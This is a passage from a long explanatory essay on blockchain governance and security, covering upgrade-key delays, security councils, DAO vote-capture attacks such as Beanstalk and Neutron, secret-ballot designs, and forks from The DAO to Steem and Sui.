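The power to pause a network causes a similar problem. On Scroll, a small group could stop the network indefinitely, and restarting it required a majority of the council. A few members could therefore have kept users' money frozen by withholding their votes. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes Scroll's solution, which was to let a minority of the council restart the network. It also suggests an alternative, a pause that expires by itself.

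Most networks have given up little of this power. L2BEAT reviewed 136 projects under its stricter rules in mid-2025. Only 26 had kept their status as layer-2 networks and only eight had reached Stage 1, according to Bankless' *keeping l2s honest*, published that summer. As of 2026, very few had reached Stage 2, according to growthepie's *ethereum l2 maturity stages*. IPTF, an Ethereum group that works on privacy, cites a 2025 study in which 86% of 129 layer-2 projects allowed immediate upgrades, giving users no time to leave. IPTF also notes that some networks advertise an "escape hatch" for withdrawing money without the operator's help, but that an operator who can upgrade the contract immediately can remove the hatch.

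### When a council makes users safer

L2BEAT warns that its stages measure who has control, not how safe the code is. A team can easily launch a Stage 2 network with badly tested code, and nobody will be able to step in when it fails. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) treats the choice between the two stages as a question of probability.

In a simple version of the calculation, a council has eight members, and any six can overrule the code. Each member has a 10% chance of being dishonest, hacked or unavailable, independently of the others. Users lose their money in either of two cases:

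- Six or more members go bad and take it. The chance of this is about 0.0023%.
- The code fails, and three or more members are bad, which leaves too few to repair it. The chance that three or more are bad is about 3.8%.

If the code has a 1% chance of failing, the council reduces the total risk to about 0.04%. The council increases the risk only if the code's chance of failing is below about one in 41,000, which few teams could honestly claim for new software.

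As with split keys, the council's members have to be independent. If there is also a 1% chance that a single break-in, like the one at Ronin, gives thieves six members' keys, the total risk rises to about 1.04%, and users would be slightly better off without the council.

Buterin thinks moving to Stage 2 too quickly would be a mistake, especially if it takes time away from strengthening the code. For cases where the full council might not respond in time, he suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks. This seems a sensible way to divide the powers, because a dishonest member could hold up withdrawals but couldn't steal anything.

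### No upgrade key, no repair

ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) argues against upgrade keys using the example of a stranger who offers to turn one unit of ether, Ethereum's currency, into two by the next day. A sensible person would refuse to send the money. They might accept if a smart contract already held the second ether and would pay out automatically. But if the stranger can change the contract overnight, the investor has to trust the stranger just as they would without the contract.

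The Parity wallet freeze of 2017 shows the danger of software that nobody can repair. Parity, a software company, offered a multi-signature wallet for ether. That July, thieves exploited a bug in it to steal about $30 million, and Parity published a corrected version. To save fees, Parity built the new wallets as small contracts that all relied on one shared contract for their working code. Each wallet permanently contained the shared contract's address, so nobody could point the wallet to a replacement.

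Parity had left the shared contract without an owner. On 6 November 2017 a user called devops199 sent it the command for setting up a new wallet, which made devops199 its owner, and then the command to destroy it. The user said this was an accident. Destroying the contract disabled 587 wallets holding about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time. The wallets' owners still had their keys, but the code needed to accept their signatures no longer existed. Only a change to Ethereum itself could have released the money, and proposals for one failed.

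Li and colleagues describe the same weakness in upgradeable contracts, where a stranger can become the owner of the replaceable code and destroy it. They found 118 contracts that someone might have been able to disable completely. Since March 2024, Ethereum has limited the self-destruct command so that it no longer erases the code of existing contracts.

Some services also need to keep up with the law. *SoK of RWA Tokenization* (2026), a survey of digital tokens that represent assets such as property or bonds, argues that the tokens' contracts must be changeable because governments update sanctions lists. It adds that a thief who gets the upgrade key could create unlimited tokens or confiscate everyone's. A court may also order the company to use the key.

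The record of bridge thefts gives some support to both sides. Ahmadvand and colleagues catalogued 72 incidents between June 2021 and July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. Mistakes in the code accounted for 43 incidents and $1.93 billion, compared with ten thefts and $176 million for stolen or misused administrative keys. An upgrade key can be used to fix mistakes in the code, but it is of little use once the money has gone. It helps most when a friendly researcher finds the mistake before a thief does, as happened with five of the 43.

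Repairs can introduce new mistakes. In April 2024 attackers stole about $300,000 from Pike Finance, a cross-chain lending service. Its team upgraded the contract to fix the flaw, but the new code arranged stored data differently, so the contract no longer correctly read the record showing that it had already been set up. According to Liu and colleagues, this let another attacker become the administrator, install a malicious version, and steal $1.6 million.

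Developers can avoid upgrade keys and still offer repairs by publishing each new version as a separate contract and letting users decide whether to move. The exchange Uniswap works this way, and its first two versions continued to run after the third came out. Nobody can force a change on users, so those who stay on an old version remain exposed to any flaws in it. *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction* (2026) cites research showing that people continued to use old addresses after developers had explicitly retired them.

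For new and complicated software, an upgrade key with a long delay is probably better than no key. The case for destroying the key gets stronger as the code gets older and simpler and more people examine it. In October 2026, L2BEAT was asking for comments on "ossification", the programmers' term for software that has stopped changing.

### Choosing the delay

A delay has to be longer than both the time defenders need to stop a thief and the time users need to leave. Suppose a bridge holds $60 million and has an upgrade key, an eight-member security council, and an emergency stop that can halt payments and cancel a pending change but can't install new code.

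Without a delay, defenders have almost no time to respond. Ahmadvand and colleagues found seven bridge thefts with known timing in which attackers first made a privileged change, such as installing new code or naming a new owner. In four of them, the attackers took the money within an hour of the change, and the fastest took 24 seconds. A 48-hour delay gives a comfortable margin if the people who can use the emergency stop might need 12 hours to respond at a weekend.

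But somebody has to watch for changes. At Yala, another of the seven, the attacker used a forgotten key to connect a counterfeit contract. That change was on the public blockchain for the 32 days the attacker waited before stealing $7.6 million.

The delay also does nothing against thieves who exploit a mistake in the existing code. A limit on how much money can leave the bridge caps how much they can steal. If the allowance starts at C₀ and refills at a rate r, and the defenders need time Δ to stop the payments, the loss is at most C₀ + r × Δ. With an allowance of $3 million that refills by $3 million a day, thieves could take at most $4.5 million in 12 hours. Ahmadvand and colleagues estimated that their full set of controls would have cut past losses 105-fold with an allowance of $1 million if defenders stopped the payments within an hour, but 18-fold with an allowance of $5 million if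 they took a full day.

The users need much longer than 48 hours. If the bridge's own operators propose a bad change, they won't cancel it, so users can protect themselves only by leaving. Suppose the news spreads slowly and nobody starts to leave for the first five days. The withdrawal limit that slows thieves also slows users. They can withdraw $3 million at once and another $3 million each day, so the last of the $60 million gets out on day 24. With a seven-day delay, only $9 million would get out in time. A 30-day delay leaves a few days to spare.

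*Beyond Stage 2* argues that even a network that can shut down after 30 days' notice is less secure than Ethereum itself, which no group can stop. Users also can't leave if Ethereum's validators refuse to process their withdrawals. According to the notes of an L2 Interop Working Group call, many rollups wait seven days before paying withdrawals to give people time to notice such censorship and organise a response. L2BEAT cut the minimum wait for Stage 1 from seven days to five in April 2026.

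A 30-day delay is too long for an urgent repair, because the announcement would show attackers where the mistake is, so the operators should halt payments first. But a dishonest operator could announce a bad change, halt payments so that nobody can leave, and wait out the 30 days. To prevent this, the countdown has to stop whenever payments stop, and the halt should expire after a fixed time. Only the council, with six of its eight votes, should be able to install a repair in the meantime. Those six could also install any other change without warning, so the delay protects users from everyone except them.

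## Choosing the people who approve, and keeping them independent

Whoever can replace six of the eight members of that bridge's council can take over the bridge without stealing a key, so a designer has to ask who appoints the key holders and who can remove them. Key holders are usually appointed by separate bodies, elected by members, selected at random, or chosen by votes weighted by tokens that anyone can buy.

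### Appointing, electing or drawing lots

Italy's Constitutional Court is a good model for appointment. The president names five of its 15 judges, parliament elects five, and the country's senior courts elect five, so none of them picks a majority. The bridge could copy this by letting its operator, a users' association, a university and a security firm name two council members each. Any six members would then include appointees of at least three bodies. Appointment also suits technical jobs, because the appointing bodies can check that a candidate understands the software. Appointment fails if the bodies aren't independent of one another, for example if the operator is the security firm's biggest customer.

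If a council is elected, the people who would suffer from a bad one can vote it out. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes two blockchain projects, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, that elect seven-member councils for six-month terms. Voters can split their votes among candidates, so a group with slightly more than an eighth of the votes can be sure of one seat, but it needs more than half to be sure of a four-seat majority.

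Neither project vets its candidates. After an election, the outgoing members have to hand over the council's multi-signature account themselves, so a defeated council could keep it. Two other projects, Arbitrum and Synthetix, use a smart contract that transfers the powers automatically.

If the holders are chosen at random, an attacker can't bribe them in advance because nobody knows who they will be. Suppose the organisers draw nine people from a large pool, and any six can act. An attacker who controls 10% of the pool has about a 0.006% chance of getting six seats. An attacker who controls 40% has about a 10% chance, and frequent draws increase the risk by giving the attacker more tries. If the organisers draw a new group every three months, this attacker has just over a 70% chance of controlling at least one group within three years.

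A draw also needs a pool of real people, since one person could enter a thousand invented names. People chosen at random may also not understand the change they are approving. A draw probably works best when the names come from a list of people somebody has already checked, although whoever keeps the list then has some control.

### Votes that anyone can buy

Many blockchain projects vote by token. A *decentralized autonomous organization*, or DAO, is a group that manages smart contracts, and often a shared treasury, through its members' votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that most DAOs give each token one vote. A holder can vote directly or *delegate*, which means lending the votes to somebody else while keeping the tokens. Some votes are held on the blockchain, where a smart contract can carry out the result. Others are held on an ordinary website,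 which is cheaper, but then somebody has to carry out the result and might not.

Token voting requires no identity checks or membership list, and it gives the most say to the people with the most money at risk. Its drawback is that anyone can buy votes on an exchange without saying how they plan to use them.

These votes are very concentrated. In *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues started with all 7,864 organisations on Tally, a website for DAO voting, and removed tests, duplicates and projects they couldn't match with price data. This left 54 organisations, of which 52 had usable data on delegates. On 5 October 2026, the largest delegate in each held 45.0% of the delegated votes on average (median 41.6%). In the median organisation, two delegates together held at least half the delegated votes, and the top ten held 97.8%.

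The same study looked at the *quorum*, the minimum number of votes for a valid decision. In 24 of the 38 organisations where delegates could reach the quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone. In another 11, all the delegated votes together fell short, so nothing could pass unless more holders took part.

Pahari and colleagues examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries on Ethereum, using a snapshot of the blockchain from September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. This is partly because 36 of the DAOs count only tokens in wallets that have registered to vote, and on average only 21% of the eligible tokens were in such wallets. Exchanges held many of the rest for customers. They usually don't vote with these tokens, but they can, as they did in the 2020 fight over the Steem blockchain.

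Rules meant to reward loyal members have also concentrated votes. Curve, a currency exchange run by a DAO, gives the most votes and the largest share of its profits to people who lock up their tokens for four years. Many don't want to wait that long, so they give their tokens to an intermediary called Convex. Convex locks them up, passes on most of the profits, and issues a substitute token that people can sell at any time. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex held 53% of Curve's votes. Convex's own token holders decide how to use many of those votes, so its majority doesn't mean that one person runs Curve.

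The third study, *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025), covers five well-known DAOs up to June 2025. In ENS, which registers names for blockchain accounts, one delegate held more than half of the delegated votes. It took 13 delegates to pass half in Compound, a lending service, and 16 in Uniswap. Messias and Ide partly blame the way people find delegates. Tally lets users sort delegates by voting power, so the biggest are the easiest to find and attract more votes.

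In earlier research cited by Pahari and colleagues, Messias and others found that an average of three voters cast a majority of the votes in Compound. The figure is three rather than 13 because many delegates don't vote. Such figures can measure tokens owned, votes delegated or votes cast, so two of them may not be comparable.

These figures show how few wallets would be enough to decide a vote, which helps estimate the smallest controlling group. They don't show who is in that group or whether the big voters work together. Two delegates with half of the votes between them may be rivals who never agree, and the people who lent them the votes can take them back. One person can also own several wallets, and a committee can share one.

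They are also a poor guide to how easily a stranger could buy control, which depends more on turnout. In the median organisation that Madhwal and colleagues studied, recent votes drew only 4.3% of all tokens, so an attacker who bought 5% could outvote everyone who usually takes part. When turnout is this low, an attentive delegate with many votes makes the system safer, because he can vote down a hostile proposal by himself.

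### What it costs to capture a vote

In April 2022 somebody used borrowed money to take over Beanstalk, a digital currency project. Beanstalk let a two-thirds majority immediately carry out any proposal that was at least a day old. The attacker proposed sending the project's funds to their own account and waited a day. They then took out about $1 billion in *flash loans*, which a borrower has to repay within the same transaction. Depositing this money in Beanstalk gave them more than two-thirds of the votes. Within that transaction they passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans, keeping about $77 million.

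Build Finance, a much smaller DAO, lost control of its token in February 2022. One person collected enough tokens to pass a proposal that put them in charge of the token's contract. Members had already defeated one attempt, but too few voted against the next. That person then created more than a million tokens, sold them, and took about $470,000 in total.

In May 2023, an attacker took control of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, by deceiving the voters rather than outvoting them. The attacker submitted a proposal that supposedly used the same code as an earlier one, and the members approved it. But the attacker had added a command that destroyed the proposal's contract, which let them put different code at the same address after the vote. The new code gave them 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 for everyone else. They took roughly $2 million in tokens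 that voters had locked up, then proposed giving control back, and that proposal passed. Users' deposits were safe because they were in contracts with no upgrade key.

In September 2026 somebody bought control of Neutron, a blockchain that had been in maintenance mode since June (White, *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*). According to Antipov's *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* (2026), a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover" looked like an experiment with AI but contained 11 commands that changed the administrators of contracts belonging to Astroport and Drop, two financial services on Neutron. These services had a multi-signature arrangement, but a vote of Neutron's token holders could overrule it.

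About 11 minutes before voting closed, the attacker bought 31.6 million tokens for $20,199 and *staked* them (locked them up in return for votes). The proposal passed, and the attacker installed a version of the contracts with a command to withdraw everything. The active phase of the attack took about 24 minutes. The contracts held about $9.3 million, according to *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026). The attacker got away with only about a fifth of the money because the operators of Neutron and of a neighbouring blockchain, Cosmos Hub, stopped both networks.

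Two other attackers had succeeded that summer. On 6 July, one spent about $4 million on tokens and took about $20.5 million from BonkDAO, which manages a treasury for a joke currency, according to Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026). The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal* reports BonkDAO's own estimate of $20 million. In August, the other spent about $951 on the tokens of Term Labs, a lending service, and took about $8.5 million (Whale Alert, *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control*, 2026).

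| Case | Price of control | Amount taken or at risk | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, 2022 | Loan fees and a deposit | $77 million | Counting only votes that people held before the proposal |
| Build Finance, 2022 | Unknown | $470,000 | A delay, and somebody with a veto |
| Tornado Cash, 2023 | The cost of making a proposal | $2 million | Checking that the code was still the code people had voted on |
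| BonkDAO, July 2026 | $4 million | $20.5 million | A veto, or a limit on what one vote can pay out |
| Term Labs, August 2026 | $951 | $8.5 million | A veto, or a delay long enough for depositors to leave |
| Neutron, September 2026 | $20,199 | $9.3 million | A 48-hour delay, or a wait before newly bought tokens count |

A higher quorum would have done little to protect Neutron. The security firm GoPlus estimated that all the staked tokens were worth about $113,000. Even if the proposal had needed yes votes from every staked token, those tokens would have cost about 1% of the money at stake. Buying that many would have pushed up the price, but the price could have risen eighty-fold before the attack stopped being profitable.

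The case also weakens a common argument for staking. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, ten of which used tokens bought on the open market. They write that no DAO that required staking had suffered such an attack, because an attacker's locked tokens would lose their value once the attack became known. That loss may deter someone who has to lock up $10 million to steal $9 million, but the Neutron attacker could accept losing $20,199.

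A delay would very likely have worked, since the operators halted both networks soon after the theft. But Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) describes the proposal as "expedited", so it moved faster than usual. As with upgrade keys, a delay helps only if somebody notices the problem and, as Madhwal and colleagues point out, somebody can cancel the proposal.

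People have often noticed hostile proposals only by luck. Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO* describes a proposal to drain the last $90,000 from Indexed Finance, a neglected DAO. An outsider spotted it and demanded a share of the profits. When the attacker apparently refused, the outsider alerted a former contributor, who warned 30,000 followers on social media. In August 2026, Binance reported that its security staff had found a proposal aimed at another DAO's $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours to go (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*).

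Paid monitoring may be more reliable. Hypernative says one of its customers, Reserve, voted down a proposal much like the BonkDAO one within 24 hours. Hypernative sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a reason to advertise the case.

Moonwell, a lending service, let its members vote on proposals but also gave its team an emergency veto, called the "Break Glass Guardian". The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an attacker spent about $1,800 on tokens and submitted a proposal that could have drained about $1.08 million. While voting was still open, 68% of the votes were against it. But Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack* notes that some members feared the attacker was saving more tokens for the last minute, which is when the Neutron attacker bought theirs six months later. Some wanted the team to use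 the veto. A veto protects members from someone who buys a majority of the votes, but it also lets whoever holds it block decisions the members want.

### Buying votes without buying tokens

An attacker can also pay people to vote a certain way. Suppose 10,000 people each own $1,000 worth of a token, and a harmful proposal would halve its value. Each of them would lose $500 if it passed, but a single vote probably won't decide the result. If the chance that it does is one in 1,000, selling her vote costs a holder 50 cents on average, so she gains by accepting $1. The buyer could get all 10,000 votes for $10,000, and the holders would together lose $5 million.

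Votes on a public blockchain are easy to buy, because the buyer can see how each wallet voted. A smart contract can hold the bribe and pay it out automatically once the vote appears.

The Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia introduced secret ballots in 1856, and most democracies have since adopted them. With a secret ballot, a voter can take a bribe and still vote as she likes, so bribing her is a poor investment. This works only if she can't prove how she voted even when she wants to, because a voter who photographs her ballot paper can still sell her vote.

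It's hard to stop online voters from proving to a buyer how they voted. One design for blockchain votes, Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, lets voters secretly change their keys, so a vote they show to a buyer may no longer count. A coordinator decrypts the votes and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the count is correct. The coordinator can't falsify the result, but can see every vote and could tell a buyer which voters kept their promises.

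A secret ballot wouldn't have helped Neutron, because the attacker owned the tokens and didn't need to bribe anyone. Secret ballots are more useful when each voter is a known person who can't transfer their vote, as on a council or in a company's IT department.

### Voting in secret on administrators' commands

*Privocracy* (Camponês, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this second situation. It works on Linux, an operating system modelled on Unix. Normally an administrator types "sudo" before a command to run it with root access. With Privocracy, a user without special powers types "privocracy" instead. A window then shows each voter the command and a request for approval. If enough voters approve, a program uses its own permissions to run the command.

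The system counts votes without revealing them by using Shamir's method. Suppose Amara and Carla vote yes, which counts as 1, and Ben votes no, which counts as 0. Each hides their vote in a random line, again modulo 17:

- Amara uses 1 + 4x.
- Ben uses 0 + 9x.
- Carla uses 1 + 6x.

Each person sends each of the others one point on their own line, as in joint key generation. Amara now has 5 from her own line, 9 from Ben's and 7 from Carla's. These add up to 21, which wraps to 4. The three points Ben has add up to 6. Anyone who knows these two sums can work out that the combined line rises by 2 per step, so its height at zero is 4 − 2 = 2. This means two people voted yes, but the sums don't show which two. Each vote comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it is either 0 or 1, because otherwise Ben could enter 50.

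Privocracy can give some voters more weight than others. It keeps working if fewer than a third of the voters' computers fail or cheat.

The system needs modest computing time and memory. With four voters, a decision took between 0.2 and 2.9 seconds, depending on how slow the network was. With about 60 voters, it took about 100 seconds. Memory use stayed below 50 megabytes for up to 25 voters and peaked at slightly over 500 megabytes in the largest test. The simulated voters answered instantly, so these times leave out the wait for people to respond, which would cause most of the delay in practice.

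Camponês and colleagues tried to estimate that delay from almost 2,800 elections in which Wikipedia's editors chose administrators. Half of the votes typically came in during the first fifth of the voting period, and three-quarters by about halfway, so a long wait gains few votes. Privocracy lets people name a trusted colleague whose vote counts for them if they don't answer in time, and limits how many votes one person can collect. In an emergency, it can announce the result as soon as the missing votes can no longer change it. People who have to vote several times a day may still start approving everything, a problem the researchers say still needs to be studied.

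The secrecy should make it easier to refuse a manager's request. Google's engineers identified the difficulty of refusing as a problem with approvals by name. A majority of voters can still order the system to reveal how everybody voted on a command. Camponês and colleagues included this so that people who approve something harmful can be held responsible, but a manager who can pressure a majority could also use it to find out who refused.

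Privocracy probably does less to prevent vote buying. A voter's computer sends a sealed version of her vote to the other voters' computers, and she could prove to a buyer how she voted by giving him the random number used to seal it.

An administrator also has to set the system up. The design assumes that the servers running the commands may spy on the vote but will follow the rules. Anyone with root access to one of these servers could ignore the vote, so an organisation would also need to remove ordinary logins, as Google and AWS do.

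### Employers, terms and removal

However an organisation chooses holders, they should have different employers and live in different countries. With a limit of one validator key per organisation, the Ronin thieves would have had to break into five organisations instead of one. At Multichain, holders outside China could have kept the service running after police detained its chief executive. But this rule wouldn't have protected Neutron's customers, because a vote costing $20,199 could overrule the holders of the multi-signature account, however independent they were. A designer should check what can overrule the holders before deciding who they should be.

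Holders should also serve fixed terms, and their access should end automatically. Sky Mavis needed its extra Ronin signature for about a month, and if the permission had then expired, the thieves would have been one signature short. Long terms give holders time to become complacent or compromised, while short terms require frequent handovers, which can go wrong. Staggered terms, which some company boards use, help with this. If two of the bridge's eight seats are filled each year, somebody who captures the selection process has to control it for three years in a row to fill six.

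The power of a vote should expire too. Neutron was in maintenance mode, Indexed Finance was neglected, and the attack on Moonwell targeted a version the project had retired. In each case most people had stopped paying attention and the tokens were cheap, but a vote could still move other people's money. A project that winds down should first return the money or give up the power to change the contracts.

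Finally, the holders shouldn't control their own removal. ParagonsDAO depends on the goodwill of each outgoing council, and at RubyGems one administrator could remove three others without asking anyone. But the Neutron attacker used a removal procedure that the holders didn't control to replace every administrator at once. White's *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* describes a less clear-cut case. In June, a vote with few participants handed a struggling currency project to a new group. The following month, about $8.3 million moved without explanation from wallets the project controlled.

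A safer procedure would limit how many holders anyone can replace at a time. On the bridge's council, each appointing body could remove only its own two members, after a public delay during which the old members keep their keys. An attacker who took control of one body would get two of the eight votes, and users would have time to leave before the attacker got any more.

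## When participants override the rules: freezes and forks

A council's vote takes effect only if the computers that run the system carry it out. On a blockchain, those computers belong to validators, who each choose which software to install. If enough of them switch to a version with different rules, the old rules stop applying, even those that supposedly nobody could change. Validators have done this to take back stolen money, and users have done it to get away from a new owner.

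### How a blockchain splits

A rule change starts when developers publish a new version of the software. Validators decide whether to install it, and so do the exchanges, wallet companies and ordinary users who run the software to check blocks for themselves. The result depends on whether the new rules are stricter or looser than the old ones.

If the new rules are stricter, computers with the old version still accept the new blocks. Programmers call this a *soft fork*. The two groups may disagree for a while, but once the stricter group's chain is longer, everybody follows it. This happened by accident in April 2026 on Litecoin, a currency based on Bitcoin's code. Some miners hadn't installed a fix for a flaw that let an attacker create coins, so they accepted a bad block and built on it. As a side effect, the fix kept miners who had installed it from working normally. The bad chain grew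 to 13 blocks before the upgraded miners coordinated and overtook it, according to the developers' review, which index.vn quotes.

If the new rules are looser or incompatible, the old software rejects the new blocks, however many there are. This is a *hard fork*. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) explains that if both groups carry on, there are two blockchains with the same history up to the split. Someone who owned ten coins before the split now owns ten on each blockchain.

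The software can't determine which side of a fork is the original. Exchanges choose which coin to sell under the familiar name, wallet companies choose which chain their apps display, and whoever owns the trademark chooses where to use it. The side that kept the old rules can lose the old name, as happened with Ethereum.

### The DAO

In spring 2016 thousands of people put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. The fund held around 15% of all ether. The contract paid refunds before recording them, so an investor could claim the same refund repeatedly. On 17 June somebody used this flaw to take nearly a third of the money.

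The contract's rules kept the stolen ether in a linked account for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to act. A volunteer group called Robin Hood used the same flaw to take money out before more thieves could, as Fortune (2016) reported. But they couldn't get back what the thief already had.

Ethereum's developers lobbied for a hard fork that would move the money by changing the blockchain. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) gives one reason the theft worried people who had never invested in The DAO. Ethereum planned to give validators power in proportion to the coins they owned, and the thief would have had nearly 5% of all coins. Opponents replied that "code is law". According to *Blockchain* (2017), they held that anything the software allows is legitimate, so nobody should reverse a theft.

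Jeffrey Wilcke led the work on Geth, the program most Ethereum operators used. In *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), he wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor "any other single entity" could make the decision. Instead, a vote of ether holders would determine whether Geth supported the fork by default. The vote came at short notice, and holders of only 5.5% of all ether took part. About 87% of the votes, weighted by ether, were in favour, which amounted to less than 5% of all ether. A quarter of the yes votes came from one address.

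Setting the default matters because most people never change it. An operator who opposed the fork had to install the update and then switch the fork off with a special command. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd had called for a vote in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* because developers can strongly influence which software people run, even though they can't force anyone to run it.

On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, the new software moved about 12 million ether from the thief's and the volunteers' accounts into a contract that paid refunds. Roughly 85% of miners followed the fork, Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). Investors withdrew about 43% of the money within six hours, CoinDesk reported.

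Some miners and users stayed on the old chain, which they named Ethereum Classic. They issued a declaration of independence that promised a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference". But the Ethereum Foundation owned the trademark and gave the name Ethereum to the altered chain. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) announced that the foundation would put its resources into the altered chain and noted that most programs would select it by default.

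Ethereum Classic has survived for ten years, but keeping the old rules has been hard. At first, somebody who received a payment on one chain could often copy it to the other and collect twice. Ethereum's software also contained a timer that made mining steadily harder, to push everyone towards a planned upgrade. Ethereum Classic's supporters wanted to preserve the rules, but they had to change them to remove the timer. Ethereum Classic also had far less mining power than Ethereum, so attackers could rent enough to rewrite its recent history. They stole about $1.1 million in January 2019 and several million more in August 2020.

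*Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) asks whether such a fork protects the investors' original agreement or breaks it, and what the outvoted 13% are owed. In this case they at least kept their coins on both chains, though they lost the name and the security that most of the miners provided.

Ethereum has not forked to reverse a theft since 2016. It left the money in Parity's wallets frozen and didn't reverse the much larger Bybit theft of 2025. Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* points out that the 2016 fork moved particular sums and left everyone else's transactions alone, so even that wasn't a rollback. This was possible because the stolen ether was stuck in known accounts. Bybit's thieves could trade theirs immediately, and undoing those trades would have hurt people who had nothing to do with the theft.

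### Bitcoin's block-size dispute

The companies and miners who tried to change Bitcoin in 2017 had far more visible support than the Ethereum fork, and they failed.

Bitcoin's limit of one megabyte per block allowed only a few payments a second. Larger blocks would allow more, but would also make it more expensive to run a computer that checks every payment, so fewer people would do it. Andresen and Hearn's attempt to raise the limit had failed by January 2016. AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), a post on an investor's blog, said in July that most of Bitcoin's main developers still considered a hard fork too risky.

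The developers preferred a soft fork called Segregated Witness, or SegWit, which makes room for more transactions by counting signatures less heavily towards the limit. Miners were slow to support it. On 23 May 2017, 58 companies, including miners with more than 80% of Bitcoin's computing power, signed a compromise called the New York Agreement. They agreed to activate SegWit, then double the basic limit to two megabytes within six months.

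Some users separately set their computers to reject blocks from 1 August onward if the miner didn't signal support for SegWit. The miners started signalling before the deadline, and SegWit took effect on 24 August. Each side has claimed credit, and it's hard to say which source of pressure mattered more.

The second half of the agreement needed a hard fork, due in November. Miners with most of the computing power could have produced the larger blocks, but thousands of users' computers would have rejected them. Miners earn their income in new coins, so they need people to buy those coins. The exchange Bitfinex said it would reserve the name bitcoin for the old chain, and traders there valued the new chain's future coins at a small fraction of bitcoin's price. On 8 November the organisers called off the fork, saying they hadn't built enough consensus.

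The keenest supporters of larger blocks had already left. On 1 August they had started Bitcoin Cash, which limited blocks to eight megabytes, and everyone who held bitcoin received one new coin for each bitcoin they held. Bitcoin Cash still exists but has never overtaken bitcoin in price.

The dispute is good evidence that owning most of the mining power isn't enough to change Bitcoin's rules, but weaker evidence that nobody controls Bitcoin. If people do nothing, the old rules stay in force, so the developers who opposed the change needed much less support than the companies who wanted it. Ethereum's developers also benefited from the default in 2016, though in their case the default was the new rules. In both disputes the side that the main developers favoured won, which fits De Filippi and Loveluck's view that a handful of developers have a lot of influence over Bitcoin. But the developers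 had that influence because others chose to keep running their software.

### Steem and Hive

Steem is a blockchain that pays people in tokens for posts on a social network called Steemit. Token holders elect 20 *witnesses*, who do the work of validators, and a 21st seat rotates among the runners-up.

In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of another blockchain, bought the company behind Steemit. The purchase included tokens that the company had long promised not to vote with. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts their share of the supply at 30%, though other accounts put the share nearer 20%. The witnesses didn't trust Sun to keep the promise, so later that month they installed software that froze his tokens.

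Sun responded by exploiting the election rules. Each account could vote for up to 30 witnesses, and its full weight counted for each. Whoever had the most votes could therefore fill all 20 seats. On a council like Illuvium's, where voters have to split their votes, a large minority would have kept some seats. Sun didn't have enough votes alone, but on 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, voted with their customers' tokens. Together, Sun and the exchanges replaced all 20 witnesses, and the new witnesses lifted the freeze.

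The exchanges hadn't asked their customers. To vote, they also had to lock up the tokens, which Steem normally takes 13 weeks to release in full. Binance and Huobi said they had thought they were supporting a routine upgrade, and withdrew their votes within days. The old witnesses won back some seats, but changing the rules required 17 of the 21, and neither side could win that many.

On 20 March the old witnesses and their supporters left and started a new blockchain, Hive, with the same code, the same posts and nearly everybody's balances, but without the tokens Sun had bought. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) had noted a year earlier that anyone could run a copy of Steemit, which it called Steemit-2, because the code was open and the data public.

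Many people who left for Hive still had tokens on Steem. In May, Steem's witnesses changed the software again and took about 23.6 million tokens, worth around $5 million, from 64 accounts, including those of several prominent Hive supporters.

The witnesses acted first in this case, though it is usually told as a story about a hostile buyer. They froze tokens that the buyer had acquired legally and hadn't yet voted with. The later use of customers' deposits was still indefensible. The witnesses also represented fewer people than one might expect from a group of 20. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) traced 892,426 Steem blocks from before the takeover back to the token holders whose votes had elected the witnesses, and found that a few large holders accounted for most of the blocks.

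### Sui freezes a thief's money

On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The thief had moved about $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators reacted. They froze the other $162 million by setting their computers to ignore any transaction from the thief's accounts.

A Sui transaction needs approval from validators backed by more than two-thirds of the staked tokens. Validators with just over a third can therefore block anyone's transactions by refusing to sign. Taking the money back was harder because the thief would not sign a transfer. Validators with most of the stake had to install new software that would move the money without the thief's signature.

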